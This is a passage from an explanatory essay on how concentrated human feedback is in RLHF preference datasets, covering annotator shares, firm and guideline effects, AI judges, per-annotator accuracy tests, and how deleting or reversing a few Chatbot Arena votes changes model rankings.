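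The actual shares were probably far from equal. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) divided the annotations by date and kept only the 80 people who had made at least 50 in the earlier period and 10 in the later one. If the other 147 had all made fewer than 60 annotations, the 80 would have supplied at least 79% of the dataset, and the effective number would be at most about 123. These figures are only a rough indication, because some of the excluded people may have made many annotations before the cutoff date and then stopped.

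The shares also depend on which version of the data a developer trains on. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) left out ties, which reduced MultiPref to 30,847 judgments and lowered the shares of people who often called a tie. *ResponseRank* instead drew one of the four annotations at random for each comparison, to imitate how developers usually collect feedback.

The number of people behind newer datasets varies widely. During 2025, 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India contributed to the Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). The median annotator completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249. At least half of the annotators completed 26 or more, which puts the total above 48,600 conversations. Nobody can have supplied more than about 0.5% of them, and the effective number of people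 was at least 195. By contrast, 17 people labelled all of the Indonesian dataset *IndoPref* (2025), and 9 of them studied or worked in information technology. A model trained on such a dataset depends heavily on a few people, though small teams may be hard to avoid in languages with less funding for data collection.

| Dataset | People | Known about the shares | Effective number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
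| Anthropic helpful-and-harmless | More than 20 | About 20 people supplied 80% | At most 31 |
| InstructGPT | About 40 | Headcount only | At most 40 |
| Anthropic red-teaming | 324 | About 50 people made 80% of attacks | At most 77 |
| OpenAssistant | Over 13,500 | A few people contributed a large part | Unknown |
| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000 | Headcount only | At most 1,000 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | About five conversations each on average | At most 1,500 |
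| MultiPref | 227 | No one above 25% | At most 227 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | No one above about 0.5% | 195 to 3,603 |
| IndoPref | 17 | Headcount only | At most 17 |

### Firms, guidelines and AI judges

Even the broad datasets look concentrated when measured by the firms that supplied the annotators. Scale AI supplied all of HelpSteer2's roughly 1,000 annotators, so the effective number of supplying firms was 1. One labelling platform likewise supplied everyone who worked on Community Alignment. A firm of this kind also influences the feedback itself. Scale AI managed quality control for HelpSteer2, where at least two people reviewed each annotation, and it decided which annotators to distrust.

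When a developer changes supplier, it may replace many of its annotators at once. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) describes OpenAI relying more on other firms, such as Mercor, which finds experts for AI companies. In a log that identifies annotators only by number, such a change would look like many unrelated departures and arrivals. An auditor would need the supplier's name on each record to see that one business decision had caused them all.

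People who write guidelines can also change every annotator's labels at once. OpenAI told InstructGPT's contractors to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A contractor could therefore reverse their ranking of the same two responses even if their own preferences hadn't changed.

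Guidelines are often reused in later projects. Wang and colleagues based HelpSteer2's guidelines mainly on those of the original HelpSteer, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* builds on the guidelines of another dataset in the series. A developer that combined several of these datasets would gain annotators, but most of the new annotators would have followed versions of the same guidelines.

UltraFeedback is even more concentrated, because GPT-4 replaced human annotators. If one AI judge made every comparison under one set of instructions, the effective number of judges is 1, regardless of the dataset's size. Asking the judge about each pair several times can average out random variation in its answers, but not its consistent preferences. Wang and colleagues list two other preference datasets, Nectar and Distilabel-Capybara, that also relied on proprietary models such as GPT-4. Their comparison of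 reward models includes five trained on data generated by GPT-4. Combining such datasets mostly adds more judgments from the same judge, not independent sources. Those judgments are also hard to trace back to people, because OpenAI has not disclosed who supplied the human feedback for GPT-4.

### Annotators who hand the work to AI

A developer's dataset can depend on an AI judge without the developer knowing. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a September 2026 article in 404 Media, reports that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI tools. Cox spoke to three contractors and obtained internal documents, one of which describes projects with more than ten thousand contractors. One contractor admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity"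 of the work. Another said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it finds using one for a task.

These accounts do not establish how common the practice is, but even a small amount could greatly reduce the effective number of sources. Suppose 10,000 annotators each supply 0.01% of the labels, giving an effective number of 10,000. If 1% of them copy their verdicts from the same chatbot, they count as one source with a 1% share, and the effective number falls to about 5,000. If 10% do so, it falls to about 99. The log would still list 10,000 people with equal shares. The drop would be smaller if the annotators used different chatbots or sometimes overruled them.

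Reviewers have trouble detecting AI use. The internal documents tell them not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern of a person's work instead. According to Cox, reviewers look for repeated words, typical AI punctuation and unusually fast work. The first two signs appear only in written text, so an annotator who just clicks on the better of two responses leaves little evidence apart from the time taken. Köpf and colleagues acknowledge that some OpenAssistant volunteers may also have used automated techniques to enter data.

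A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose a response at random and sometimes deliberately chose the worst one. They doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating too. That may be true for common prompts that many people judge, but it is less likely to be true for unusual ones.

### Exposure and effect

Label shares measure a model's exposure to each source, not the source's influence. The red-teaming study is one of the few in which researchers checked whether uneven participation affected their findings. Ganguli and colleagues wanted to know which kinds of model were hardest to attack, but some participants made far more attacks than others, and some were much more skilled. To estimate the differences between the AI models, they fitted a statistical model that gave each participant a separate baseline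 for skill and adjusted for how harmful the participant's stated intention was and which platform they used. The main results still held after these adjustments.

So about 50 people made most of the attacks without noticeably distorting that comparison. However, the check does not cover the harmlessness reward model that Anthropic also trained on comparisons from these conversations. The prolific participants could have affected what that model learned even if they did not change which AI models looked safest.

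Label shares also can't be used to detect a bias that annotators share, such as the preference for longer summaries among OpenAI's contractors. Ferrara and colleagues built a dataset in which each response ended with a signature. Sixty simulated annotators, four of whom voted on each pair of responses, tended to favour names associated with a particular gender and race. A model that had used the different kinds of name equally often used the favoured kind with a probability of 0.96 after ordinary DPO training.

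Ferrara and colleagues propose giving each annotator a number for how strongly that person favours some feature, such as long answers, and estimating these numbers while training the model. The method requires knowing who made each judgment, and they describe MultiPref as one of the few public datasets that include this information. Without it, the method can use only one number for everyone, so it cannot distinguish a preference that most annotators hold from a strong preference held by a few prolific ones.

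Knowing who gave each label is not always enough to compare two annotators' biases in this way. The two must also have judged some of the same pairs, or be linked through other annotators whose pairs overlap with theirs. MultiPref has many such links because four people judged each comparison. InstructGPT would have few even if OpenAI published its log, because most of its comparisons have a label from only one contractor. Ferrara and colleagues also prove that the votes determine only how annotators differ from one another. If everyone favours long answers, a researcher cannot tell from the votes whether long answers are better or everyone shares a bias towards them.

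Most identifiers are also valid only within one dataset. The numbers in Anthropic's red-teaming data are arbitrary, so they do not reveal whether a prolific contributor also worked on another company's data. Someone who supplied 2% of the labels in each of five datasets would look like five minor contributors.

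## Accuracy scores and tests on annotators the model has not seen

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the percentage of test comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the response the annotator chose. To create a test set, they normally shuffle all the comparisons and set some aside before training. *ResponseRank*, for example, describes setting aside 2,000 MultiPref comparisons at random. Holding out comparisons stops a model from scoring well by memorising its training data, but annotators who dominate the training set will also dominate the test set, as probably happened in Anthropic's calibration test.

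### High accuracy that most annotators would reject

Suppose 20 annotators supply 10,000 comparisons, each between a brief answer and a detailed one. Two of them supply 4,000 each and always choose the brief answer. The other 18 supply about 111 each and always choose the detailed one. A reward model that gives each response the same score regardless of who is judging will be most accurate if it scores the brief answers higher. In a random test set of 1,000 comparisons, about 800 come from the two prolific annotators, so the model's accuracy is about 80%, even though its predictions match the choices of only 2 of the 20 annotators, or 10%.

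A larger test set would make the 80% figure more precise but no more informative. Accuracy would also mislead a developer who used it to choose between models, because a model that always favoured detailed answers would agree with 18 of the 20 annotators but score only 20%.

If annotator i supplied a share sᵢ of the test comparisons and the model predicts that person's choices with accuracy aᵢ, the two figures are

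accuracy on a random split = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₙaₙ

average accuracy per annotator = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)/n

Accuracy averaged over all examples differs from accuracy averaged over annotators only if the model predicts prolific annotators better or worse than occasional ones. Equal scores therefore do not show that the data came from many people in similar amounts.

Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, scored models that predict whether people find a tweet offensive, both on all labels pooled together and as an average of each annotator's separate score. The 819 annotators labelled about 60 tweets each on average, with a standard deviation of 131, which implies an effective number of about 142 people. The researchers used F1 instead of accuracy. F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions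 that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. A model with a separate output layer for each annotator scored 74.2 on the pooled labels and 61.9 on the per-annotator average. A simpler model, trained only on majority votes, scored lower on the pooled labels (72.0) but higher on the per-annotator average (66.8).

Uneven contributions probably explain part of this. The accuracy gap between the least active quarter of annotators and everyone else was 0.14 for the model with separate layers, compared with 0.03 for the simpler model. But the two models' ranking also reversed on a dataset about irony, to which 74 people had contributed almost equally. A model given the annotator's identity can raise its pooled score just by learning that some people label texts "ironic" more often than others, even if it is poor at predicting which texts a given person will label that way.

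### Splitting by annotator

A developer can test how accurate a model is for people it has not learned from by assigning whole annotators, rather than individual comparisons, to the training set or the test set. The developer then calculates accuracy for each annotator, publishes the average and the lowest values, and compares accuracy between annotators who supplied training data and those who supplied none. Both groups should judge the same new prompts, because otherwise a difference between them might come from the prompts.

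Splitting by annotator does not help much without the per-person figures. Suppose we divide the 20 annotators into five groups of four, with the two prolific ones in different groups. We train five models, each on four of the groups, and test each model on the group it did not train on. Every training set includes at least one of the prolific annotators, so all five models favour brief answers. Three of the test groups contain only occasional annotators, and accuracy there is zero. In each of the other two, the prolific member supplies 92% of the comparisons, so accuracy is 92%. The overall result depends on how we average:

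| Averaging method | Accuracy on held-out annotators |
|---|---|
| Pool all 10,000 comparisons | 80% |
| Average the five groups | 37% |
| Average the 20 people | 10% |

Comparing accuracy on annotators the model trained on with accuracy on held-out annotators would not reveal the problem either. Across the five models, average accuracy per person is 10% for both groups, because the models disagree with the 18 occasional annotators whether or not those annotators' feedback was used in training. A large drop in accuracy on held-out annotators suggests that a model has learned habits peculiar to its training annotators, but influence can still be concentrated when the drop is small.

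The precision of the test depends mainly on how many annotators the developer holds out. If accuracy varies between annotators with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average for eight held-out annotators has a standard error of about 3.5 points, however many comparisons each judges.

Per-person scoring is fairly common in research that tries to predict individual judgments instead of a majority vote. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of that field, lists several such measures. But scoring a model against individual labels does not necessarily give each annotator equal weight. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition in which the organisers compared each prediction with the annotator's own label, averaged the errors for each text, and then averaged across texts. Annotators who labelled more texts therefore counted for more.

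Low accuracy for one person also has several possible explanations. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms for predicting individual ratings on 46 datasets. Errors were larger for people whose ratings often differed from others' ratings of the same texts, but there was no significant evidence that errors were larger for people who had rated fewer texts. If reward models behave similarly, an annotator with a low score may have unusual views, and collecting more labels from that person might not help much.

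### Experiments with unfamiliar annotators

The case for splitting by annotator goes back at least to *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019). The paper studied three datasets in which crowdworkers wrote the examples rather than judging responses. OpenBookQA has 5,457 science questions by 84 people, and CommonsenseQA has 11,096 questions by 132 people. MNLI has about 400,000 sentence pairs from 380 people. Its task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

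The researchers first gave BERT, an early language model, the identity of each example's writer. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, they trained BERT to recognise the five most prolific writers in each dataset from the text alone. It did this well for CommonsenseQA (F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91) and poorly for MNLI (below 0.5). One person had written 24% of OpenBookQA, and BERT recognised that person's questions with an F1 score of 0.8.

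Geva and colleagues then held out five sets of five occasional writers from each dataset and compared the results with random splits of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower for all five sets. Results on the other datasets were mixed, with differences ranging from -9.5 to +6.5 points on CommonsenseQA and from -4.6 to +2.5 on MNLI. The OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA test sets were small (about 44 questions in one case), so the individual figures are imprecise.

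A drop in accuracy might also mean that the held-out writers wrote harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues held out each of the most prolific writers in turn, then moved 10% to 30% of that writer's examples into the training set while keeping its size constant. If the examples were just hard, seeing a few of them should not have helped much. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA but hardly changed on MNLI. This is good evidence that BERT was learning the habits of particular writers in the two smaller datasets. The researchers recommend using different annotators for training and testing. The effect of annotators' habits may be weaker for preference comparisons, since choosing between two responses reveals less about a person than writing a question does.

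Newer models show a similar pattern on tasks closer to preference judgments. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) used data from 2,614 annotators to train Llama 3 8B, with the kind of output layer that reward models use, to predict how individuals had rated texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. On new texts rated by annotators seen in training, giving the model the annotator's identity improved its predictions considerably, while giving it their age, gender, race and education helped a little. For annotators it had not seen, neither made a meaningful difference.

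An identity number the model had never seen could not have helped it predict a new annotator's judgments, but demographic information might have. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the earlier gain from demographics came mostly from annotators whose combination of traits was unique in the test set, so the description identified them individually. A developer who had tested only annotators the model had already seen might have concluded that it had learned how demographic groups differ.

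OpenAI ran two tests of this kind on InstructGPT. In the first, Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors in their training data with 72.4% accuracy and those of the held-out group with 69.6%. The 2.8-point difference suggests that the reward models learned little that was specific to individual contractors. However, every contractor had passed the same screening, which favoured people who agreed with the researchers. A small drop can also occur when feedback is highly concentrated, as the 20-person example shows, so accuracy for each contractor would have been more informative.

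The second test used new contractors who had not supplied any training data. They came from the same two firms as the original contractors but had not taken the screening test. They ranked the finished models much as the original contractors had, and preferred every version of InstructGPT to the GPT-3 baselines. They agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the original team. This test is better evidence than the first that the results did not depend on screening, but it doesn't show that they would hold for people outside those firms. OpenAI also split the prompts by customer, so no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and test data.

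Testing the finished language models, as the second test did, is useful because a reward model may match annotators better than the language model trained on it does. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) examined how annotators and models prioritise conflicting principles, such as being accurate and reducing a patient's anxiety. They found that reward models trained on human preferences can reproduce annotators' priorities closely, but that RLHF may not pass those priorities on to the language model.

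### Comparisons that divide annotators

Average accuracy also mixes comparisons on which all annotators agree with ones that split them. *Diverging Preferences* classifies 39% of MultiPref comparisons as contested, a higher rate than in HelpSteer2. Most disagreements came from things like ambiguous prompts or different preferences about answer length, not from mistakes. The researchers trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B on each dataset and tested them on 500 held-out comparisons. The standard Bradley–Terry models were 65% to 68% accurate, but the gap between the scores they gave the two answers was about as large on contested comparisons as on agreed ones. Training the models on every annotator's label instead of the majority's did not change this.

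The researchers used the score gap to predict which comparisons were contested, treating a smaller gap as a sign of disagreement. They then calculated the probability that this method would rank a random contested comparison as more divisive than a random agreed one. The standard models scored 44% to 49%, slightly worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

On MultiPref, a reward model that predicts both an average score and how much annotators' opinions vary around it detected contested comparisons with a probability of 62%, against 46% for a standard model trained on majority labels. The two models' accuracies were 66.4% and 66.3%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen no reason to prefer either.

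AI judges had the same problem. One picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref comparisons where annotators disagreed, although a tie would often have been a better verdict, and in 73% of those where they agreed on a preference.

These results do not show which annotators' preferences the models learned. A reward model that strongly favours one answer to a contested prompt could match the preference of most annotators or of a few prolific ones. An auditor with annotator identities could check by calculating the model's accuracy in predicting each annotator's choices on contested comparisons alone. Including uncontested comparisons makes the accuracy scores more similar across annotators. For example, if annotators agree on 60% of comparisons and the model gets all of those right, its accuracy is still 60% for an annotator whose choices it gets wrong on every contested comparison.

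### Biases that the whole pool shares

The September 2026 experiments by Ferrara and colleagues show which biases a test on held-out annotators can detect and which it would miss. Their dataset of signed responses had 60 simulated annotators in three groups of 20. All three groups tended to favour names associated with women. Two also favoured names associated with Black people, while the third tended to disfavour them.

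Ordinary DPO training raised a small Qwen model's probability of choosing a woman's name to 0.96 and its probability of choosing a name associated with Black people from 0.52 to 0.99. A third of the annotators had leaned against the second preference, but the trained model's choices barely reflected their dissent. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters changed by a similar amount.

A quality score did not reveal that the small model had absorbed a strong bias under DPO, or that Ferrara and colleagues' corrected method, BA-DPO, had removed most of it. The researchers removed the signatures and had a separate reward model score the responses. The small model's average score rose from −3.30 before DPO to −2.63 after it. With BA-DPO, the score was about the same, at −2.66 or −2.76 depending on the version, but the probabilities of the two kinds of name were only about 0.55 and 0.60.

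The researchers also tested BA-DPO on MultiPref, where the annotators were real people. Ordinary DPO lengthened the small model's answers by an average of 96 tokens, from 289 to 385, and the larger model's by 68 (a token is a word or part of one). BA-DPO prevented about half of the increase in both cases.

Since longer answers are sometimes better, Ferrara and colleagues also measured accuracy separately on two kinds of held-out comparison: those where one response had at least one and a half times as many words as the other, and those where the lengths were closer. After DPO, the small model was 13 points more accurate on the first kind, which suggests that it relied on length to predict the annotators' choices. With BA-DPO, the difference was between 0 and 2 points. The same check worked for formatting too. DPO hardly changed how often the small model used headings, lists and similar markup,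 but it still produced a difference of about 7 points. The check doesn't require annotator identities, but someone has to specify the feature first. A difference doesn't prove bias, because comparisons between long and short answers might be easier to predict for legitimate reasons.

Suppose we hold out ten of the simulated annotators. If some belong to the group that disfavours names associated with Black people, the trained model will predict their choices badly, and its accuracy on each annotator will reveal the conflict. Ferrara and colleagues similarly found that a single estimate of bias for all 60 annotators predicted the dissenting group's votes on names associated with race no better than chance. But most of the ten will favour women's names, as the training annotators did, so the model will predict those choices well. The better it has learned this shared bias, the higher its accuracy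 on held-out annotators will be.

Detecting a shared bias therefore requires annotators from a different pool, or a standard other than annotators' votes. MultiPref allows a limited comparison between pools because it includes both crowdworkers and experts. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The two pools gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these comparisons, counting a tie as a verdict, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

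Despite these differences, the ranking of the six AI models in the dataset was the same for both pools. Jha estimates that with ten models of similar quality, there is an 86% chance that at least one would change place, and that with 20 models a change is almost certain. A stable ranking of a few models is therefore weak evidence that the choice of annotators made no difference.

The 9.2% figure is hard to interpret because two people can agree by chance. Suppose there are no ties and, for every prompt, 80% of crowdworkers and 80% of experts prefer the same response. When two crowdworkers agree with each other and two experts agree with each other, the two pairs would still pick opposite responses about 11% of the time, even though the pools are identical. Jha also found that three AI judges agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts', by 4 to 7 points. This suggests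 some real difference between the pools, although the gap may partly reflect less consistent verdicts from the experts.

More annotators per comparison would help separate chance disagreement from a difference between pools. With four people from each pool, an auditor could split each pool's annotators into two pairs and measure how often pairs from the same pool pick opposite winners. If pairs from different pools do so more often, the excess is evidence that the pools have different preferences.

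## Removing a few judgments to see whether the result changes

To measure how much a model would change without one person's feedback, a developer can choose a result, delete that person's records, refit the model and compare the result before and after. Accuracy on held-out annotators doesn't measure this. The developer should choose the result in advance, because anyone who checks hundreds of results will probably find one that changed.

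Which records to delete depends on the question. Suppose people cast 1,000 votes between two AI models, A and B. A wins by 501 to 499, and the result being checked is which model leads.

| Deleted votes | Votes left (A–B) | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 from annotator Q, who split them evenly | 481–479 | A |
| All 10 from annotator R, who gave A 8 of them | 493–497 | B |
| 10 at random | Varies | B about 17% of the time |
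| 3 votes for A | 498–499 | B |

Deleting everything from one known source measures that source's influence. Q supplied four times as many votes as R but has no influence on which model leads. Deleting random votes tests whether the result depends on which votes the developer happened to collect. Deleting the worst-case set, the votes whose loss would change the result most, shows how few votes the result depends on. The three votes in that set could come from three strangers, so a worst-case test alone reveals little about how concentrated the feedback is among people.

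### Finding the most influential votes

The best-known worst-case tests concern Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous AI models, and vote for one or declare a tie. The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to give each model a single score, then ranks the models by score. Developers use the same formula to train reward models, which score individual responses instead.

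Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, tested how few votes must be removed to change such a ranking. They used historical vote sets that the Arena project had published, not the live leaderboard. The main set has 57,477 human votes, which form about 1.65 billion pairs. Deleting each pair in turn and refitting the scores would be impractical, and testing larger groups this way would take far more computation.

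They therefore adapted a shortcut called Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation (AMIP), which Tamara Broderick, one of the team, had developed with other colleagues in 2020. It starts with an ordinary fit to all the votes. For two chosen models, it then estimates how much the gap between their scores would change if each vote were missing. The estimate comes from an influence function, which treats a deletion as a small reduction in the vote's weight and extends the effect in a straight line until the weight is zero:

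estimated change in scores = −H⁻¹ × x × (y − p)

Here x records which two models competed, y is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, and p is the probability that the first model wins, given the fitted scores. H is a matrix that describes how much information all the votes together provide about the scores.

With only models A and B, H is a single number, 1,000 × 0.501 × 0.499, or about 250. The score gap is ln(501/499), or 0.0040. For a vote that A won, y − p is 0.499, so deleting it shrinks the gap by about 0.499/250, or 0.0020. Two deletions should therefore produce a tie and three should put B ahead, and a recount of the votes gives the same result.

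Unexpected votes have more effect, as in reward model training. If the fitted scores give a strong model a 90% chance of beating a weak one, deleting a vote for the weak model changes the scores nine times as much as deleting a vote for the strong model, and in the opposite direction.

Huang and colleagues add up the estimates for the most influential votes, delete those votes and refit the scores exactly. They check whether any model would drop out of the top five by comparing models inside it with models outside it, starting with the closest pair and stopping at the first reversal. The procedure takes under three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes.

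A reported reversal is certain, because the final refit does not use the approximation. Failing to find one is weaker evidence, because AMIP ranks votes by their separate effects, and several votes can have a large effect together even if none looks important alone. Statisticians call this masking. Firms X and Y in the made-up dataset of 1,000 comparisons were a similar case, because each could replace the other. The reported number of votes is enough to change the result, but because of masking, a smaller number might also be enough.

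### How many votes it took

Huang and colleagues tested several platforms similar to Chatbot Arena. Vision Arena covers questions about images, WebDev Arena building web pages, and Search Arena models that search the web. They also tested MT-bench, in which 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to 80 carefully designed questions.

| Vote set | Judges | Deleted to change the leader | Share of votes | Deleted to change the top group |
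|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% | 29 |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% | 75 |
| Vision Arena | Users | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% | 125 |
| WebDev Arena | Users | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% | 160 |
| Search Arena | Users | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% | 25 |
| MT-bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% | 40 |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% | 92 |

The last column allows for uncertainty in the scores. Models share a rank if their confidence intervals overlap, and the result changes whenever a model joins or leaves the top group. For Search Arena, changing the result this way took fewer deletions, since another model could join the leader without overtaking it.

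Random deletions had much less effect than targeted ones. The researchers deleted a random 1% of each vote set 100 times. The leader changed only in the human votes from Chatbot Arena, in 23 of the 100 trials. Each of those trials removed about 575 votes, whereas deleting two well-chosen votes was enough to change the leader.

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) needed more deletions than the earlier study for some of the same rankings. They changed the leader by deleting 5 votes from Chatbot Arena, 50 from Vision Arena and 179 from WebDev Arena. For MT-bench's human judgments they needed 92, the same number as the earlier study. Both teams confirmed their results by refitting, so the larger numbers suggest that a search can easily miss a smaller set, not that the smaller numbers are wrong.

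Reversing votes generally took fewer changes than deleting them, because a reversed vote takes support from one model and gives it to the other. Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed Chatbot Arena's leader by reversing 3 votes and WebDev Arena's by reversing 12. They needed 13 times as many changes on average to move the lower-ranked model far enough ahead that the two models' confidence intervals no longer overlapped.

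Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more robust because of its expert annotators and carefully written questions. Annotator expertise cannot be the whole explanation, because the ranking based on an AI judge's verdicts was also fairly robust. MT-bench also has only six models, compared with 64 in the Chatbot Arena votes, so its top-ranked model may have had a clearer lead.

### The two votes

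Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 ranked highest in the Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4-1106-preview first and GPT-4-0125-preview second. Deleting two votes in which GPT-4-0125-preview lost to much weaker models moved it into first place.

In one judgment, a user asked how to write Python code that others could install with pip, Python's standard installation tool, and preferred an answer from Vicuna-13b that stopped abruptly and left out several steps. In the other, a student asked for challenging C++ projects to put on a CV and preferred a list from StripedHyena-Nous-7B that was mostly about AI applications and had little to do with C++.

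Huang and colleagues gave both pairs of answers to a later model, GPT-5.1, which rated the GPT-4 answers clearly better. The users may have been careless, or they may have had reasons that an AI judge would miss, such as wanting a shorter answer. Under a Bradley–Terry model, the stronger AI model can sometimes lose, so a few such defeats are normal. Deleting only one model's defeats would bias the ranking in its favour.

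The calculation uses only the names of the two models compared and the outcome, not the content of their answers. Any other defeat of GPT-4-0125-preview by the same two models would have had the same effect, so the two users had no special power over the ranking.

### A fragile ranking does not imply a powerful voter

Rankings that don't rely on voters can be fragile in the same way. Huang and colleagues found that deleting 17 of 109,892 professional basketball games changed the top-ranked team. In both basketball and Chatbot Arena, the top rank was probably fragile because the leading competitors were almost equally strong.

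They tested this explanation by removing every Chatbot Arena vote that involved the second-placed model. The leader then led its nearest remaining rival by a wider margin, and changing the leader took 38 deletions instead of 2. After they removed the models in second to fifth place, it took 63. Near-ties therefore explain much of the fragility, but 63 votes is only about 0.1% of the original total. In the original ranking, deleting a single vote was enough to swap the models in 10th and 11th place.

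More votes do not necessarily make a ranking less sensitive to deletions. The abstract of a 2026 keynote also called *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* reports that sensitivity depends on the signal-to-noise ratio and does not disappear as data accumulate. In the two-model example, A won 50.1% of 1,000 votes, and deleting 3 votes (0.3%) changed the leader. If A had won 50.1% of 100,000 votes, changing the leader would take 201 deletions, still only 0.2% of the votes.

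In their conference slides, Huang and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a finding is questionable if removing less than 1% of the data changes it. This is a reasonable warning against treating the first-placed model as clearly better than the second, but it is not a threshold for concentration. Suppose the 1,000 votes came from 100 people with 10 votes each, and everyone chose between A and B by coin toss. About 17 people would have given A at least 7 votes, and removing any one of them would put B in the lead, even though all 100 people supplied equal shares of the votes.

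The comparison between human and AI judges supports the same conclusion. Huang and colleagues found that neither rankings based on human judgments nor those based on AI judgments were consistently more fragile. If one AI model made all the judgments in a vote set, the set would have the highest possible concentration by judge, but the worst-case test would not detect this.

### Removing all of one person's votes

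To test for a powerful voter, an auditor would delete all of one person's votes, refit the scores, restore the votes and repeat this for every other voter. The auditor needs a record of who cast each vote, but doesn't need to search for the worst-case set of votes. Bradley–Terry scores for a few dozen models are quick to fit, so an auditor could often do every refit exactly.

Removing all of one person's votes can give a very different result from the worst-case test, because those votes need not all favour the same model. In the worst-case sets that Huang and colleagues examined on Chatbot Arena, every vote affected the gap between the two models in the same direction. If a real voter cast both of the decisive votes against GPT-4-0125-preview but also many votes for it, removing that person could leave the order unchanged or widen the gap. Removing someone who cast hundreds of votes in the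 same direction could have a large effect, even if each vote had little effect by itself.

One could combine the two tests by searching for the smallest group of people whose removal would change the leader. The size of that group would resemble the Nakamoto coefficient, but it would measure influence instead of label share. This is an illustration, not an established measure.

MT-bench's 58 annotators made 3,355 comparisons, or about 58 each. Changing which model ranked first required deleting 92 comparisons, all chosen for their large effect. Removing one average annotator would therefore probably not have changed the leader, though removing a very prolific one might have.

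Oyarhoseini and colleagues give a formula that estimates the effect of removing a whole group of votes. It adds up the estimated effects of the individual votes, then corrects the total once based on the votes that remain. An auditor could use it to estimate the effect of removing all the votes by one person. The researchers used it for removing all the votes involving one AI model, as happens when a developer retires a model. The most influential model in the Chatbot Arena data took part in 6.2% of the votes, and removing it changed the positions of 28 other models, one of them by 10 places. On MT-bench, a similar removal deleted 30% of the comparisons but left the order of the other models unchanged.

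Grouping votes by person could also help identify careless voters. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) argues that a single careless vote often looks the same as an honest difference of opinion, and suggests comparing the model rankings that each user's votes imply. A random voter's ranking should agree poorly with everyone else's, but so might the ranking of someone with unusual tastes.

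### Retraining without a source

The Arena votes in these tests rank finished models, so deleting two votes would not have changed how any of those models behaved. Developers could apply the same test to a reward model, since they fit it with the same formula, but this would take much more computation because a reward model is a large neural network rather than a list of 64 scores. Two training runs on identical data can also produce slightly different models, so a developer would have to repeat each run to separate the effect of removing a person from chance. Three runs for each of MultiPref's 227 annotators would total 681, plus several on the full dataset.

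No published study appears to have removed individual annotators' judgments and reported how the reward model's scores changed. OpenAI's InstructGPT test with five groups of contractors came close, but Ouyang and colleagues reported only the reward models' accuracy, not how much the models' scores differed from those of a model trained on all the groups.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) compares models trained on feedback from only one group, across seven architectures. Models trained on feedback from liberals scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on feedback from conservatives, and models trained on women's feedback scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. The choice of group can therefore affect a model's behaviour, but these results don't show what would happen if a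 developer removed one group from a mixed dataset. For example, training only on Firm Y's records would teach a model the full preference for short answers, although removing those records from the full dataset changes nothing.

Giving some annotators less weight is a milder form of removal. *RE-PO* (2025) describes a method that estimates each annotator's reliability during training and gives less weight to labels from those with low estimates. On MultiPref, it raised a Llama model's length-adjusted win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares models' answers. The weights evidently affected the finished model, but the method changed many people's weights at once, so the improvement cannot be traced to any one of them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests going further and excluding all labels from annotators whose answers are too inconsistent.

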